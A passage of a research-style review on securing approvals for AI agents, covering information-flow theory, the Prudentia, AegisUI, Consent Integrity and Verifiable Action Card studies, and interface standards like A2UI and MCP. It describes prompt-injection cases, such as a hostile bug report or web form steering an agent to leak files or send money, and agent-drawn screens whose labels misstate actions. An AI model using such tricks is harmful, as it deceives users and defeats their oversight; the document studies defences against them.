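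Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition to prevent this. Attackers may learn what a program is meant to release, but they must have no control over what it releases or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a short program:

if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

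Here *z* is secret and *y* is public. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program releases the secret, and one who can copy a different secret into *z* controls which secret it releases. If an agent asks the user after every violation, the hostile bug report gives its writer both kinds of control, because it causes the request and determines which file would be released, leaving the user's answer as the only protection.

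Equivalently, the condition is that an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give the example *p* := *u* × *s*, where *s* is secret, *p* is public and *u* is an untrusted number that starts at zero. An attacker who only watches sees *p* = 0 and learns nothing, but one who changes *u* to 1 sees the secret, so the program is not robust.

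Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, define the condition by comparing four runs of a program. The secret input is either *v*₁ or *v*₂, and the attacker's input is either *w*₁ or *w*₂. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the run with secret *v*ᵢ and attack *w*ⱼ, and let ≈ₚ mean that two runs look the same to someone who sees only public data. Declassification is robust if, for all choices of these inputs,

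*r*₁₁ ≈ₚ *r*₂₁ ⟹ *r*₁₂ ≈ₚ *r*₂₂

If the attacker can't tell the two secrets apart with one attack, they can't do it with another. The full definition ignores inept attacks, which reveal less than the program was meant to release, because a badly chosen *w*₁ could otherwise make a sound program look unsafe.

### Transparent endorsement and nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues added a matching condition for endorsement, called transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Suppose Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. If the labels let Bob submit "Alice's bid plus one" without being able to read her bid, he will always win by the smallest possible margin. The auctioneer's mistake is to endorse a bid based on information that Bob couldn't see.

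Using the same four runs, and writing ≈ₜ when two runs agree on all trusted data, the condition is

*r*₁₁ ≈ₜ *r*₁₂ ⟹ *r*₂₁ ≈ₜ *r*₂₂

If switching between the two attacks doesn't change the trusted data when the secret is *v*₁, it must not change the trusted data when the secret is *v*₂ either. The secret therefore can't affect what the attacker gets endorsed. The definition also excludes some uninteresting inputs.

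Cecchetti and colleagues can guarantee robust declassification on its own only for programs that never endorse anything, and transparent endorsement on its own only for programs that never declassify anything. Nonmalleable information flow covers programs that do both. It applies the two implications up to each point in the runs it compares, assuming that any earlier declassification or endorsement had the same result in those runs.

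Kanniwadi and Myers have since found a simpler definition. A program *p* has the property if, for every real attacker *A*ᵣ, there is a weaker attacker *A*ᵢ with

⟦*p* | *A*ᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A*ᵢ⟧

The brackets stand for everything that happens when the program runs alongside that attacker, including what the attacker learns. For nonmalleable information flow, the weaker attacker can read public data and overwrite untrusted data, but cannot "maul" data, which means changing it in a way that depends on values the attacker hasn't read. Bob's bid is an example. For robust declassification, the weaker attacker can only watch. For transparent endorsement, the weaker attacker can overwrite data but cannot read or maul it.

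To enforce nonmalleable information flow, according to *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (2025), it is enough to forbid any change to the labels of data that is both secret and untrusted:

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Public | no change needed | may be endorsed |
| Secret | may be declassified | **neither** |

The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so it may also forbid some harmless exceptions. Cecchetti and colleagues' language also allows endorsement only when untrusted data has not influenced the decision to endorse.

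### Treating an approval as an endorsement

Kolluri and colleagues use "endorsement" to mean relabelling a piece of data, and they contrast it with approving a single call. One can also see an approval as a narrow endorsement, because the software treats that one call as if trusted data had steered it, although untrusted data did. Neither Kolluri and colleagues nor Cecchetti and colleagues propose this interpretation, but it makes the objection to asking after every violation more precise.

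If an approval is an endorsement, the request should come from a trusted context, which rules out a request caused by a hostile bug report. A fixed rule, such as always asking before a payment, doesn't ensure this by itself, because an injected instruction can still make the agent propose the payment. The request comes from a trusted context only if the agent decided to make the call, or to ask for endorsement, before it read anything untrusted.

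The interpretation also shows which calls the software should block. When the agent tries to post the file of secrets, Microsoft's software has already labelled the agent's context both untrusted and private, a combination whose labels should never change. The blind copy is similar because the report is secret from the stranger, whose document supplied the address. This is the main argument for blocking such calls in the rule table even when a user is available to answer.

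The comparison is limited because endorsing a value in these formal languages only changes its label, while a person can add information that the software didn't have. They may know that an address belongs to the boss's assistant, or they can phone the head of department. The theory does not cover this, so it cannot prove that asking is unsafe. But someone who clicks "approve" without checking anything only changes the label, as the formal operation does. Myers and colleagues also accept that strict robustness is too restrictive for many systems, and they define a weaker version in which endorsed data may influence what a program releases.

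### Planning to need fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, who include Costa and Köpf from the FIDES team, argue that earlier tests hid an advantage of label checks. The tests compared secure agents that had to work without any approvals with unprotected agents that could act freely. In practice, many unprotected agents ask before every consequential action. The paper's abstract defines autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without approval while preserving security. The experiments report two other measures. Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task *i*, and let *v*(τᵢ) be the number of calls in it that violate the policy, each of which requires an approval. Then

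load = the sum of *v*(τᵢ) over all completed tasks

TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*

TCR@0 is the agent's task completion rate (TCR) when the software blocks every violation, and TCR@∞ is its rate when someone approves every request.

Their agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES whose planner is also given the policy for each tool and the label of its own context, so it can avoid calls that would need approval. Before the planner opens a variable containing untrusted text, it has to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, or open it without endorsement and accept an untrusted context. Prompts and a planning tool produce this behaviour, and the code that enforces the policy is unchanged. A poor plan can therefore lead to extra requests or failed tasks but does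 not disable the checks.

Endorsement saves the most effort when the instructions arrive as untrusted data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The planner also decides to ask before reading the email, so hidden instructions in the email cannot have caused the request. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, so a user who overlooks a hidden eleventh item will get no further warning. Separate approvals would at least have shown each action. Kolluri and colleagues did not let the agent ask for blanket permission to release secret data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

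When a task requires no consequential action after reading, the planner can skip asking the user for endorsement. In one trace, the user wanted summaries of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The agent opened both texts and finished without asking the user to endorse anything. The policy covers only tool calls, though, so it would not protect a user who clicked a link that an attacker had put in the email.

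### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

Kolluri and colleagues compared Prudentia with FIDES and two simpler agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action, and the other has one label for its whole context and asks only when a call violates the policy. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed for two of the four models, averaged over five repetitions. The last column shows the load, which is the total number of approvals on completed tasks.

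| Model and agent | No approvals | At most one per task | No limit | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 28.0 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, one label | 38.4 | 66.6 | 72.2 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 50.3 | 54.6 | 56.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 42.5 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5, basic | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, one label | 43.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1 | 72.7 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
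| GPT-5, Prudentia | 72.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks without approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. It also beat FIDES without approvals on two smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by 9 and 6 percentage points. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed more tasks without approvals than Prudentia and needed fewer approvals overall, so the extra planning seems to depend on a capable model.

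The load counts only completed tasks, so it makes an unsuccessful agent look better than it is. The load for FIDES with GPT-4o is low partly because that agent completed fewer tasks. Real users would also see approval requests from failed runs, which often contained many rejected calls.

With GPT-4o, the only model with cost estimates, Prudentia cost about twice as much per task as FIDES, or slightly more, and four to ten times as much as the one-label agent. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, and the largest average was only about six US cents per task.

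WASP tests web-browsing agents, here on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Across four models, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of the 48 GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of the 36 Reddit cases. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals, while the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per task. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model, because its planner never saw the injected text that confused the basic agent.

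These results are less impressive than they look because WASP has only two ordinary user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. The agent can do both without reading what other people wrote, so it never has to choose between failing a task and trusting a stranger's text.

### Fewer requests or more completed tasks

With GPT-5, blocking every violation instead of approving it lowered the one-label agent's task completion rate by 29 percentage points, but lowered Prudentia's by only 7. Better planning therefore makes blocking a more practical default. One approval per task was enough to recover nearly all of Prudentia's loss, which supports asking a person in the few cases that remain. Those are also likely to be the hard cases, in which the agent can't continue without acting on something an outsider wrote.

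AgentDojo can't settle whether asking is worth the risk, because no people took part. Kolluri and colleagues assumed an ideal approver who allows every legitimate call and stops every malicious one. With such an approver, asking can only help. For a real one, suppose a fraction *q* of violations are attacks and the approver wrongly allows a fraction *e* of those. Let *B* be the benefit of a legitimate action and *H* the harm from a successful attack. If the approver allows every legitimate call and the cost of interruptions is negligible, asking is better than blocking when

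(1 − *q*)*B* > *qeH*

For example, if an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate action does good, and the approver misses one attack in ten, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of violations are attacks. If the user can undo the action and the harm is only ten times the benefit, that threshold rises to 50%, which is why the rule table requires approval for reversible changes. However, the fraction of violations that are attacks, *q*, isn't fixed, because attackers who know that violations lead to approval requests have a reason to cause more violations.

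## Interfaces written by the model: forms, buttons and embedded apps

Agents, and the servers that supply their tools, can now give the user forms, buttons and small applications as well as text. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) uses the example of booking a restaurant table. In a chat, the user suggests seven o'clock, learns that it is full and has to ask what else is free, whereas a form lets the user pick a free time and click once. A model-authored interface is a form, button or screen whose content a model generated while running.

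Developers also want to use these interfaces for approvals. One use listed on A2UI's project page is "approval dashboards" that an agent generates on the fly.

A click on such a screen is weak evidence of consent, because whoever wrote the screen chose the button's label, the hidden values attached to it and the action it starts. In the blind-copy case, the agent could draw a card that shows the report and the boss's name above a "Send" button, and put the stranger's address in the button's hidden values. The card, like the agent's narration, is the agent's own account of the action, and a user who clicked "Send" would have agreed only to what the card showed.

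A2UI, MCP Apps and MCP elicitation all limit what the author of a screen can do. These limits mostly protect the host application and the user's secrets, and do much less to ensure that a click has the effect the screen suggests.

### A2UI: the agent describes a screen and the host draws it

Google designed A2UI for agents that run on another organisation's servers and so cannot draw in the user's application directly. The agent sends a description of the screen as structured data, and the host application draws it with its own components. The production release is version 0.9.1. A2UI (2025), the specification for version 1.0, is a release candidate that the project last updated in June 2026. It works like this:

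1. The host tells the agent which catalogues it supports. A catalogue lists the components an agent may use, such as buttons and text fields, and the functions those components may call.
2. The agent creates a surface, which is an area of the screen, and sends components and data to fill it.
3. The host checks the message against a schema, which specifies the fields a message must have and their types, and then draws the components. It stores whatever the user types locally.
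4. When the user clicks a button, the host looks up the values that the agent attached to it. It sends them to the agent with the name of the event, which the agent also chose.
5. The agent's software decides what to do with the event.

The agent cannot send executable code, so a hostile screen can't run a script in the host application. Some functions, such as opening a web link, run only when the user clicks something, so the agent can't open pages by itself. But the agent still supplies both the link and the label on the button. It may also change the screen at any time while the surface is open, and the message that reports a click has no field for the label the user saw.

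In A2UI's developer guide *Handling User Actions*, the host sends the event as soon as the user clicks, with no confirmation step. The agent then usually turns the event into a "hidden user query" for its language model. In the guide's example, the query is a sentence stating that the user submitted a reservation for a certain number of people at a certain time. An event can therefore lead to any tool call the agent can make, unless something else checks the call. Some frameworks, such as AG2, let developers declare buttons together with the server code that handles them, which limits what a click can trigger.

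Version 1.0 also has an optional field in which the agent describes in advance what a click means, such as "Submitted order #123". The host sends this description back with the click. An agent that has read a hostile email could therefore write a statement and receive it back as if it came from the user. If the software labels everything the user sends as trusted, the record no longer shows the email's influence. It would be safer to give the click and its description the same trust label that the agent's context had when the agent drew the screen, and to treat only what the user typed as the user's own words.

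Some calls don't need a click. In version 1.0, a component can get the value it displays, or the result of a validity check, from a function. The host sends the call to the agent if it doesn't have that function. The specification's examples are lookups, such as checking a provider's ID. But drawing the screen can be enough to start such a call, so developers need to make sure that no function available this way changes anything.

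### MCP Apps: a server's page in a sandboxed frame

With MCP Apps, a tool server supplies a small web application instead of a description. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) proposed the extension, and its specification has been stable since January 2026. The server's developers usually write the page in advance, so a model may not have written any of it. The user is still in much the same position as with a model-written interface, because the host application didn't write the page either.

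1. The server declares the page as a resource and links it to one or more tools.
2. The host can review the page's code before displaying it.
3. The host runs the page in a sandboxed iframe, a frame that the browser isolates from the application around it.
4. The host passes tool results to the page, and the page sends messages back through a channel that the host can log.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the frame prevents an embedded app from accessing the host application's page or stealing cookies. But the app can call any tool on its own server, and it can ask the host to act through other services the user has connected, for example to schedule a meeting. An event in the frame can therefore trigger a consequential tool call without the agent's model deciding to make it.

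The documentation requires the user's consent for actions through other connected services. The original announcement by Model Context Protocol (2025) lists consent for tool calls that start in the interface as one of four security measures, but only as something that hosts "can require", so a host that never asks for consent is still following the proposal.

Hosts can also restrict which tools an app may call, according to a newer version of the Model Context Protocol documentation. nanoHUB's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)* explains that each tool also has a visibility setting. By default both the model and the app may call the tool, and hosts refuse an app's call to any tool whose setting excludes apps. Since the server supplies this setting, it helps more against mistakes in an honest server than against a hostile one. Reviewing the page's code also gives limited protection, because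 the reviewer doesn't see the data that will fill the page later.

An app can also report the user's actions to the model. The launch post by Model Context Protocol (2026) includes sample code in which an app adds the sentence "User selected option B" to the model's context. An app could add that sentence even if the user had selected nothing.

Google has published sample code that puts an A2UI screen inside an MCP App. The code calls one tool when the app starts, before the user clicks anything. When the user clicks a button, the code uses the event's name as the tool name and the button's attached values as the arguments, so whoever wrote the button determines the whole tool call. Little can go wrong in Google's demonstration because it only edits text, but a payment tool connected in the same way would need a check by the host or the server.

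Google also describes the reverse arrangement, in which an A2UI message contains the code of an MCP App and a special component runs it in a sandboxed frame. Whether A2UI sends data and not code, as intended, therefore depends on which components the host's developers put in the catalogue.

### MCP elicitation: a server asks the user for input

A tool server sometimes needs information from the user partway through a call. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, provides two modes for this. Form mode works as follows:

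1. The agent calls a tool. Instead of a result, the server returns a message for the user and a list of fields, which can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list.
2. The host draws the form. It must make clear which server is asking, let the user review and change the answers, and offer ways to decline and cancel.
3. The user accepts, declines or cancels. Closing the window counts as cancelling.
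4. The host repeats the tool call with the user's answer attached, and the server continues.

Because the host draws the form, the server cannot add scripts or control the layout. It still supplies the question, the label on each option and the value each option returns, and the label and value can differ. In one of the specification's examples, the user sees "Red" and the server receives a colour code. The server can also supply default answers, which hosts that support defaults should pre-fill, so a user in a hurry may submit an answer that the server supplied.

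The server runs the tool, so an "accept" can lead directly to a consequential action. The specification describes acceptance as the user having "explicitly approved and submitted with data", but the user has approved only the form. Kodathala and colleagues tested form mode in MCP's Python toolkit and found that it passes the server's text to the client unchanged and does not tie the answer to any specific effect. In their local test, with placeholder data, two different payments produced identical requests, and both ran after an "accept". They describe this as a finding about the design and the clients that display the forms, not as a vulnerability in a running service. The tool's arguments stay on the server, as their audit of agent runtimes found, so the server can change them after the user answers, but the agent cannot.

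The specification forbids servers from using form mode to ask for sensitive information, such as passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, and requires URL mode for these. It defines sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions. A "yes" to a payment is not a secret or credential, so the ban doesn't clearly cover it, although the specification elsewhere calls URL mode essential for payment processing.

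In URL mode, the server sends the address of a web page where the user completes the request. The host must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and must not fetch the page in advance. It must open the page so that neither the host nor the model can read the page or what the user types there. An "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the host doesn't learn the outcome directly. The server must check that the person who completes the request is the one who started it, because otherwise one user could trick another into granting access to the wrong account.

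Of these designs, URL mode comes closest to preventing the agent from producing the approval itself, because the agent cannot read the page or write on it. But the server chooses the page and often runs it, so the approval still depends on the server. If the user's bank ran the page, a payment approval there would be independent of both the agent and the server.

Agents can now use the same forms. Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them through, has adopted both modes and requires the client to identify the agent that is asking. A form from an agent can be fully model-authored, with a question and default answers that the model wrote after reading untrusted content.

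### A valid message with a false label

A schema can check that a button's label and action are both text, but not that the label accurately describes the action. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) gives the example of a button labelled "View invoice" whose hidden action deletes the user's account. The message passes the schema check because it contains every required field and each field has the right type.

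They tested whether software could detect such messages before the host draws them. No public collection of real messages existed, so they generated 4,000 artificial ones in their own format, which resembles A2UI's. The messages covered five kinds of application, including bookings and workflow approvals. Uddin and Hajira left 3,000 of them harmless and altered the other 1,000 in one of five ways:

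- adding fields that ask for passwords or card details
- connecting part of the display to confidential data
- reordering a workflow so that approval comes before the checks
- flooding the layout with filler
- putting a reassuring label on a destructive action

They converted each message into 18 numbers, such as its size, layout depth and number of sensitive words. Then they trained three standard detectors and tested them on 800 messages, 200 of which were malicious.

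| Detector | Training data | Malicious messages caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | harmless and malicious, with labels | 148 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | harmless only | 147 | 39 |
| Isolation forest | mixed, without labels | 87 | 28 |

(The 28 is calculated from the detector's reported precision.) The random forest did best overall, but the autoencoder caught almost as many attacks without training on any, which would help a new product with no record of past attacks.

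The random forest caught every flooded layout, while reassuring labels on destructive actions were the hardest to detect. One of the 18 numbers targeted them specifically:

inconsistency score = (reassuring labels on risky actions) ÷ (all components in the message)

In a screen with 20 components, one false label gives a score of only 1/20, or 0.05, and barely changes the other numbers. Uddin and Hajira suggest examining each component separately instead of averaging over the whole message. This matters for approvals because a single false label can mislead the user.

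The test is weak evidence of performance in real use. Uddin and Hajira point out that all the data were artificial, that they used a single split into training and test sets, and that nobody tried to evade the detectors. A quarter of the test messages were malicious. If only one in 1,000 were, the random forest, at the same rates, would correctly flag about 74 messages in every 100,000 and raise about 500 false alarms, so about seven in eight alarms would be false.

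A better detector would still have trouble with A2UI. The destructive actions in the test, such as deleting an account, had names that made their effects clear. In A2UI, an event name is just an identifier that the agent's software interprets, so the host often cannot tell what a click will do until there is a tool call to inspect.

### An event may propose an action but not approve it

So an event from an interface the model wrote may propose an action but should never count as approval of it. When the user clicks a generated "Send" button, the resulting tool call should go through the same label checks and policy as any other call. If the policy requires approval, the host application should write its own approval request from the call and show it to the user. In the blind-copy case, the user would click "Send" on the agent's card and then see both addresses in the host's request.

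Under this rule, one click on a generated form is enough if the policy lets the call run without approval, as it might for a search for free tables. The same applies to calls from an MCP App. Elicitation is harder to handle because the host sees the server's question but not what the server does with the answer. The host can ask for approval before it makes the original tool call, but it can only pass on an answer to the server's question once the form appears.

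Mantis' *Composer generative UI* documents a system at MIT that follows part of this rule. Mantis is a tool for exploring maps of data, and its chat assistant, Composer, can put tables, cards and buttons in its replies. The model must choose these from a closed catalogue and cannot supply HTML, scripts or web addresses. Each button can start one of six actions. Three of them require a second click to confirm: adding items to a collection, running a task and sending a follow-up message. These buttons stay disabled until the reply is complete, and each action runs at most once per message. In a read-only mode, the server and the client both block all three.

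Another of the six actions puts text in the user's input box without sending it. The user can edit, send or delete it, so the text is only a proposal.

The second click is independent of the model only if the model doesn't write the text that goes with it. If the client just repeats the model's label, the user answers the same question twice, and the second click only prevents accidental clicks. For any new action that changes something, Mantis requires a "client-derived confirmation description", meaning that the client program must write the text. The documentation does not include this requirement for the three existing actions.

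The model would have more trouble faking the click itself, because its output reaches the browser as validated data that cannot contain code. But two of the three actions, running a task and sending a follow-up, give an agent an instruction that the model may have written. Even an exact display of that instruction does not show which tool calls will result from it. The user's confirmation therefore covers only the instruction, and any consequential call the agent makes afterwards needs its own approval.

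## Writing the approval request from the action itself

To write its own approval request, the host application needs an accurate description of the action from a source other than the agent. Electronic signatures raised a similar problem long before agents did. A digital signature covers a string of bytes, but the signer reads what is on the screen, and a compromised program can display one document while the signer's key signs another. The requirement that the displayed document match the signed one is known as "what you see is what you sign".

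Banks and makers of hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, meet this requirement with a trusted display. Weng explains that a secure chip sends the payment details straight to the screen, bypassing the computer's ordinary software, which malware may have altered. The user can then compare the payee and amount on the device with the payment they meant to make.

### Accurate requests that nobody can read

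An accurate display is little use if the user can't understand it. On Ethereum, a blockchain that runs financial programs as well as payments, wallets often show a request as hexadecimal codes or raw data fields. Approving such a request without understanding it is called blind signing. In *Clear Signing*, an announcement on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Bruikman (2026) says that blind signing has contributed to billions in losses, including those from the hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

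The announcement launched ERC-7730, a standard format for descriptions that wallets use to put transactions into plain words. Anyone may write a description. Independent reviewers check it, and each wallet decides whose reviews to trust. Ledger, the wallet maker that started the standard, says in its documentation that the signing device verifies the added text and that the transaction never changes. A wrong description could still mislead users, so they now depend on the reviewers as well as the device.

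Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, studied whether plain wording helps. They first showed eight simulated requests to 30 people, most of them experienced wallet users. The participants would have signed a phishing request 40.0% of the time and a genuine login 46.7% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. In a separate survey of 50 people, 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at fields such as the expiry time.

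Qin and Duan then built a prototype that decodes each request into a sentence, for example that a named program may spend up to 100 units of a currency until a certain date. In an experiment with 128 participants, half used an imitation of a popular wallet and half used the same imitation with the decoded text. The second group identified risky requests more accurately and reported less mental effort. Participants had no real money at stake. The prototype also gave each request a green, yellow or red risk rating, so some participants may have followed the colour without reading the sentence.

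### How agents differ from wallets

Weng argues that the wallet solution doesn't transfer directly to coding agents. A hardware wallet is separate from the computer the user suspects, so it can write the display, but a coding agent normally writes the display itself even though it is the component under suspicion. Trusted rendering therefore needs a program outside the agent that observes the action.

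The other difference is that the action may be hard to explain. A payment has a payee and an amount, which the user can understand after a little decoding. A coding agent often acts through shell commands, which are text instructions for the operating system to run programs. A command's effect can depend on a script in another file or on code it downloads, and an attacker can disguise the command so that the user can't understand it even when shown an exact copy. The email with the blind copy is more like a payment, because showing the user its recipients is enough to reveal the problem.

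### Consent Integrity

Weng calls the property that approvals should have Consent Integrity. Let *A* be a consequential action, and let *R*(*A*) be a description of it written by a mediator, a trusted program that sits between the agent and the outside world. A system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions for every such action:

1. Truthful rendering: the user sees *R*(*A*), which the mediator computes from *A* itself and not from the agent's narration.
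2. Faithfulness: *R*(*A*) includes every fact about *A* that matters for security, even if someone has disguised the action. These facts include network destinations, running downloaded code, reading credentials, irreversible deletion, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the agent's workspace.
3. Trusted path: the user sees the request and answers it through a channel that the agent can neither draw on nor answer.
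4. Binding: no other action *A*′ ≠ *A* runs on the approval given for *R*(*A*).

No real system can fully meet the faithfulness condition, because no program can work out the effects of every possible command. For example, an analyser may be able to read almost nothing in an unfamiliar compiled program. Weng therefore concentrates on one kind of failure, the silent approval bypass, in which a security-relevant action runs after approval even though the mediator neither showed the relevant fact nor flagged the action as high-risk or uninspectable.

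The weaker version of Consent Integrity keeps the other three conditions but only requires the mediator to show the facts that a particular analyser, *D*, can reliably extract. If *D* cannot classify an action, the mediator must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The user may then get a request that explains very little, but the target is zero silent approval bypasses, so the user should never get a reassuring request for a dangerous action.

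### What the prototype caught and what it flagged needlessly

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It handles a command as follows:

1. It strips out filler and undoes common encodings.
2. It looks for the dangers listed under the faithfulness condition.
3. If the command runs a local script, it reads the script and looks for the same dangers there.
4. It checks its record of which files the agent wrote, built or downloaded, so that it can report a downloaded file as code from the network.
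5. If it can positively clear the command as harmless, it lets the command run without a request. Otherwise it writes a request, and includes the agent's narration only as text labelled untrusted.

Weng tested the analyser on two public collections he had not written. He generated 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, which lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The tldr-pages project documents normal use and contains 28,798 example commands for 6,503 tools. The percentages in the first row and the 59.5% are calculated from his other figures.

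| What the prototype did | Known abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a request that names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Wrote a request marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command pass silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |

So the prototype caught 90% of the abuses, but it could explain only about a third of those it caught. For the rest, the user would learn only that the analyser had failed to clear the command. That tells the user almost nothing, because the mark was even more common on ordinary commands than on abuses. (The two collections cover different tools, so the comparison is rough.)

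The 10.0% includes some fairly harmless commands. Of the 133 that passed, 85 wrote to temporary directories, which the analyser treats as safe, and 8 were basic operations such as creating a directory. Another 19 wrote to project files that become dangerous only if a later step uses them. The remaining 21 were abuses hidden inside normally harmless tools, which the analyser missed.

Both headline figures depend on the trust list, which names the tools that may run without a request if the analyser finds no danger. All the silent passes went through tools on the list. Of the ordinary commands, 83.4% were uninspectable only because their tool wasn't listed. Adding a tool to the list spares the user needless requests about it but lets through any misuse of that tool that the analyser doesn't recognise.

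A better analyser can help somewhat. When Weng extended the prototype to detect more writes outside the workspace and more attempts to read credentials, among other changes, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But he argues that a mediator that only inspects commands before they run will always face this trade-off. Avoiding it would probably require monitoring programs as they run.

The 87.0% may overstate the burden on a real user. The collection counts each documented example once, so an obscure tool can count as much as one that agents use all day. But even at a fraction of that rate, a developer whose agent runs hundreds of commands would see far too many of these requests.

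Weng also wrote 22 attack cases, and the prototype explained or flagged all of them. He warns against relying on this result, because an earlier version scored perfectly on his own cases but missed common abuses of trusted tools.

The prototype leaves out two parts of the design, total mediation and the trusted path, which Weng specifies and assumes work. Total mediation means that the agent can act only through the mediator. The truthful-rendering and binding conditions both depend on it, because the mediator cannot describe or stop an action that bypasses it. Weng also used a stand-in program instead of a live agent, so the results mainly show how well the analyser recognises dangerous commands.

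### The Verifiable Action Card for browser agents

Actions in a web browser are easier to describe than shell commands, because the structure of a web form usually shows where the data will go. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval system for agents that operate a browser. These agents receive a page as a numbered list of buttons and fields, with labels written by the page's author. In one test case, a button labelled "Save draft" transfers money. If the confirmation repeats that label, the user sees a request to save a draft, even when neither the agent nor the browser is compromised.

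Provenance fencing, one of the five components of the Verifiable Action Card, marks everything from the page as untrusted before the model reads it. Irshad and colleagues intend the marks mainly as a signal for later checks, and don't rely on the model to follow the marks.

Before any action that might be irreversible, trusted code builds an action descriptor from the form itself. The descriptor lists the type of action, the site that will receive the data, the recipient, the amount and any file to be uploaded. For the disguised button, it would show a transfer, the attacker's account and the amount.

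The card displays this descriptor in the browser's own interface, where the web page cannot restyle it or push part of it out of view. "Deny" is the most prominent button. The card also shows whether the details came from the user's instruction or from the page.

A risk gate determines which actions need a card. It checks structural signs, such as whether a click submits a form, and does not use the label. It raises the risk level if the recipient or the amount does not appear in the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something. Other submissions need only one tap.

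Finally, execution binding checks the outgoing request against the approved details and stops it if the recipient or amount has changed.

The descriptor can't fully represent the blind-copy case. The published procedure stores only one recipient, and each recipient field it finds overwrites the one before. For an email with two recipients, the card would therefore show only one, and the approver wouldn't see that the message also goes to someone else, even though the card was built from the real action.

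The risk gate would have trouble with the same email. To catch look-alike addresses, it requires the recipient's address or domain to appear in the user's instruction. A user who asks the agent to email "my boss" has typed neither, so the boss's real address would probably trigger the same warning as the stranger's.

### What the browser tests measured

Irshad and colleagues tested the system on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They ran five models in a working browser, and the test server recorded what each agent actually submitted. A short program stood in for the user. The pooled results, from 293 trials, were:

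| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Requests per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Confirmation based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

A confirmation based on the label gave almost no protection, while the card stopped every attack and barely affected the completion rate. No legitimate task failed after the simulated user refused something (a false-block rate of 0%), so the 22% that failed with the card failed for other reasons. Provenance fencing made no measurable difference to security, because the risk gate checks the user's instruction for the recipient and amount whether or not the page's text is marked.

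Without any approval, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time according to the abstract, but 80% to 100% according to the introduction. The results for individual models support the abstract's range. Attacks succeeded 68% of the time with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 80% with Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-32B, 83% with gpt-oss-120b and 100% with Qwen3.6-27B. The introduction's range is correct only without Gemini, which the paper lists among its "open-weight" models although Google has not released its weights.

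The top of the range is unreliable because Qwen3.6-27B had only seven trials across all four set-ups. Gemini and gpt-oss-120b account for 248 of the 293 trials and were the only models tested on every scenario. A separate run on GPT-4.1 gave 80% without approval and 0% with the card.

The simulated user limits what the 0% result can show. When it sees a confirmation based on the label, it refuses only if the text contains an alarming word, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was not in the user's instruction. When it sees the card, it refuses only if the risk gate has raised a warning. It never compares the recipient with the task. The test therefore shows that the gate's warnings and the final check together covered all 13 attacks, but not that a person reading the card would notice anything wrong.

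Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference between 72% and 0% to what the user is shown, arguing that the simulated human is the same in both cases. But the two versions follow different rules, and only the one with the card benefits from the gate's warning. A fairer test would have added the same warning to the label-based confirmation.

The 0% false-block rate is also partly due to the choice of tasks. In the legitimate scenarios, the form either had no outside recipient or used details that the user had supplied, so there was little for the gate to flag. A legitimate invoice would trigger a warning if the user had not named the payee, and this simulated user would refuse to pay it.

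### A card for the blind copy

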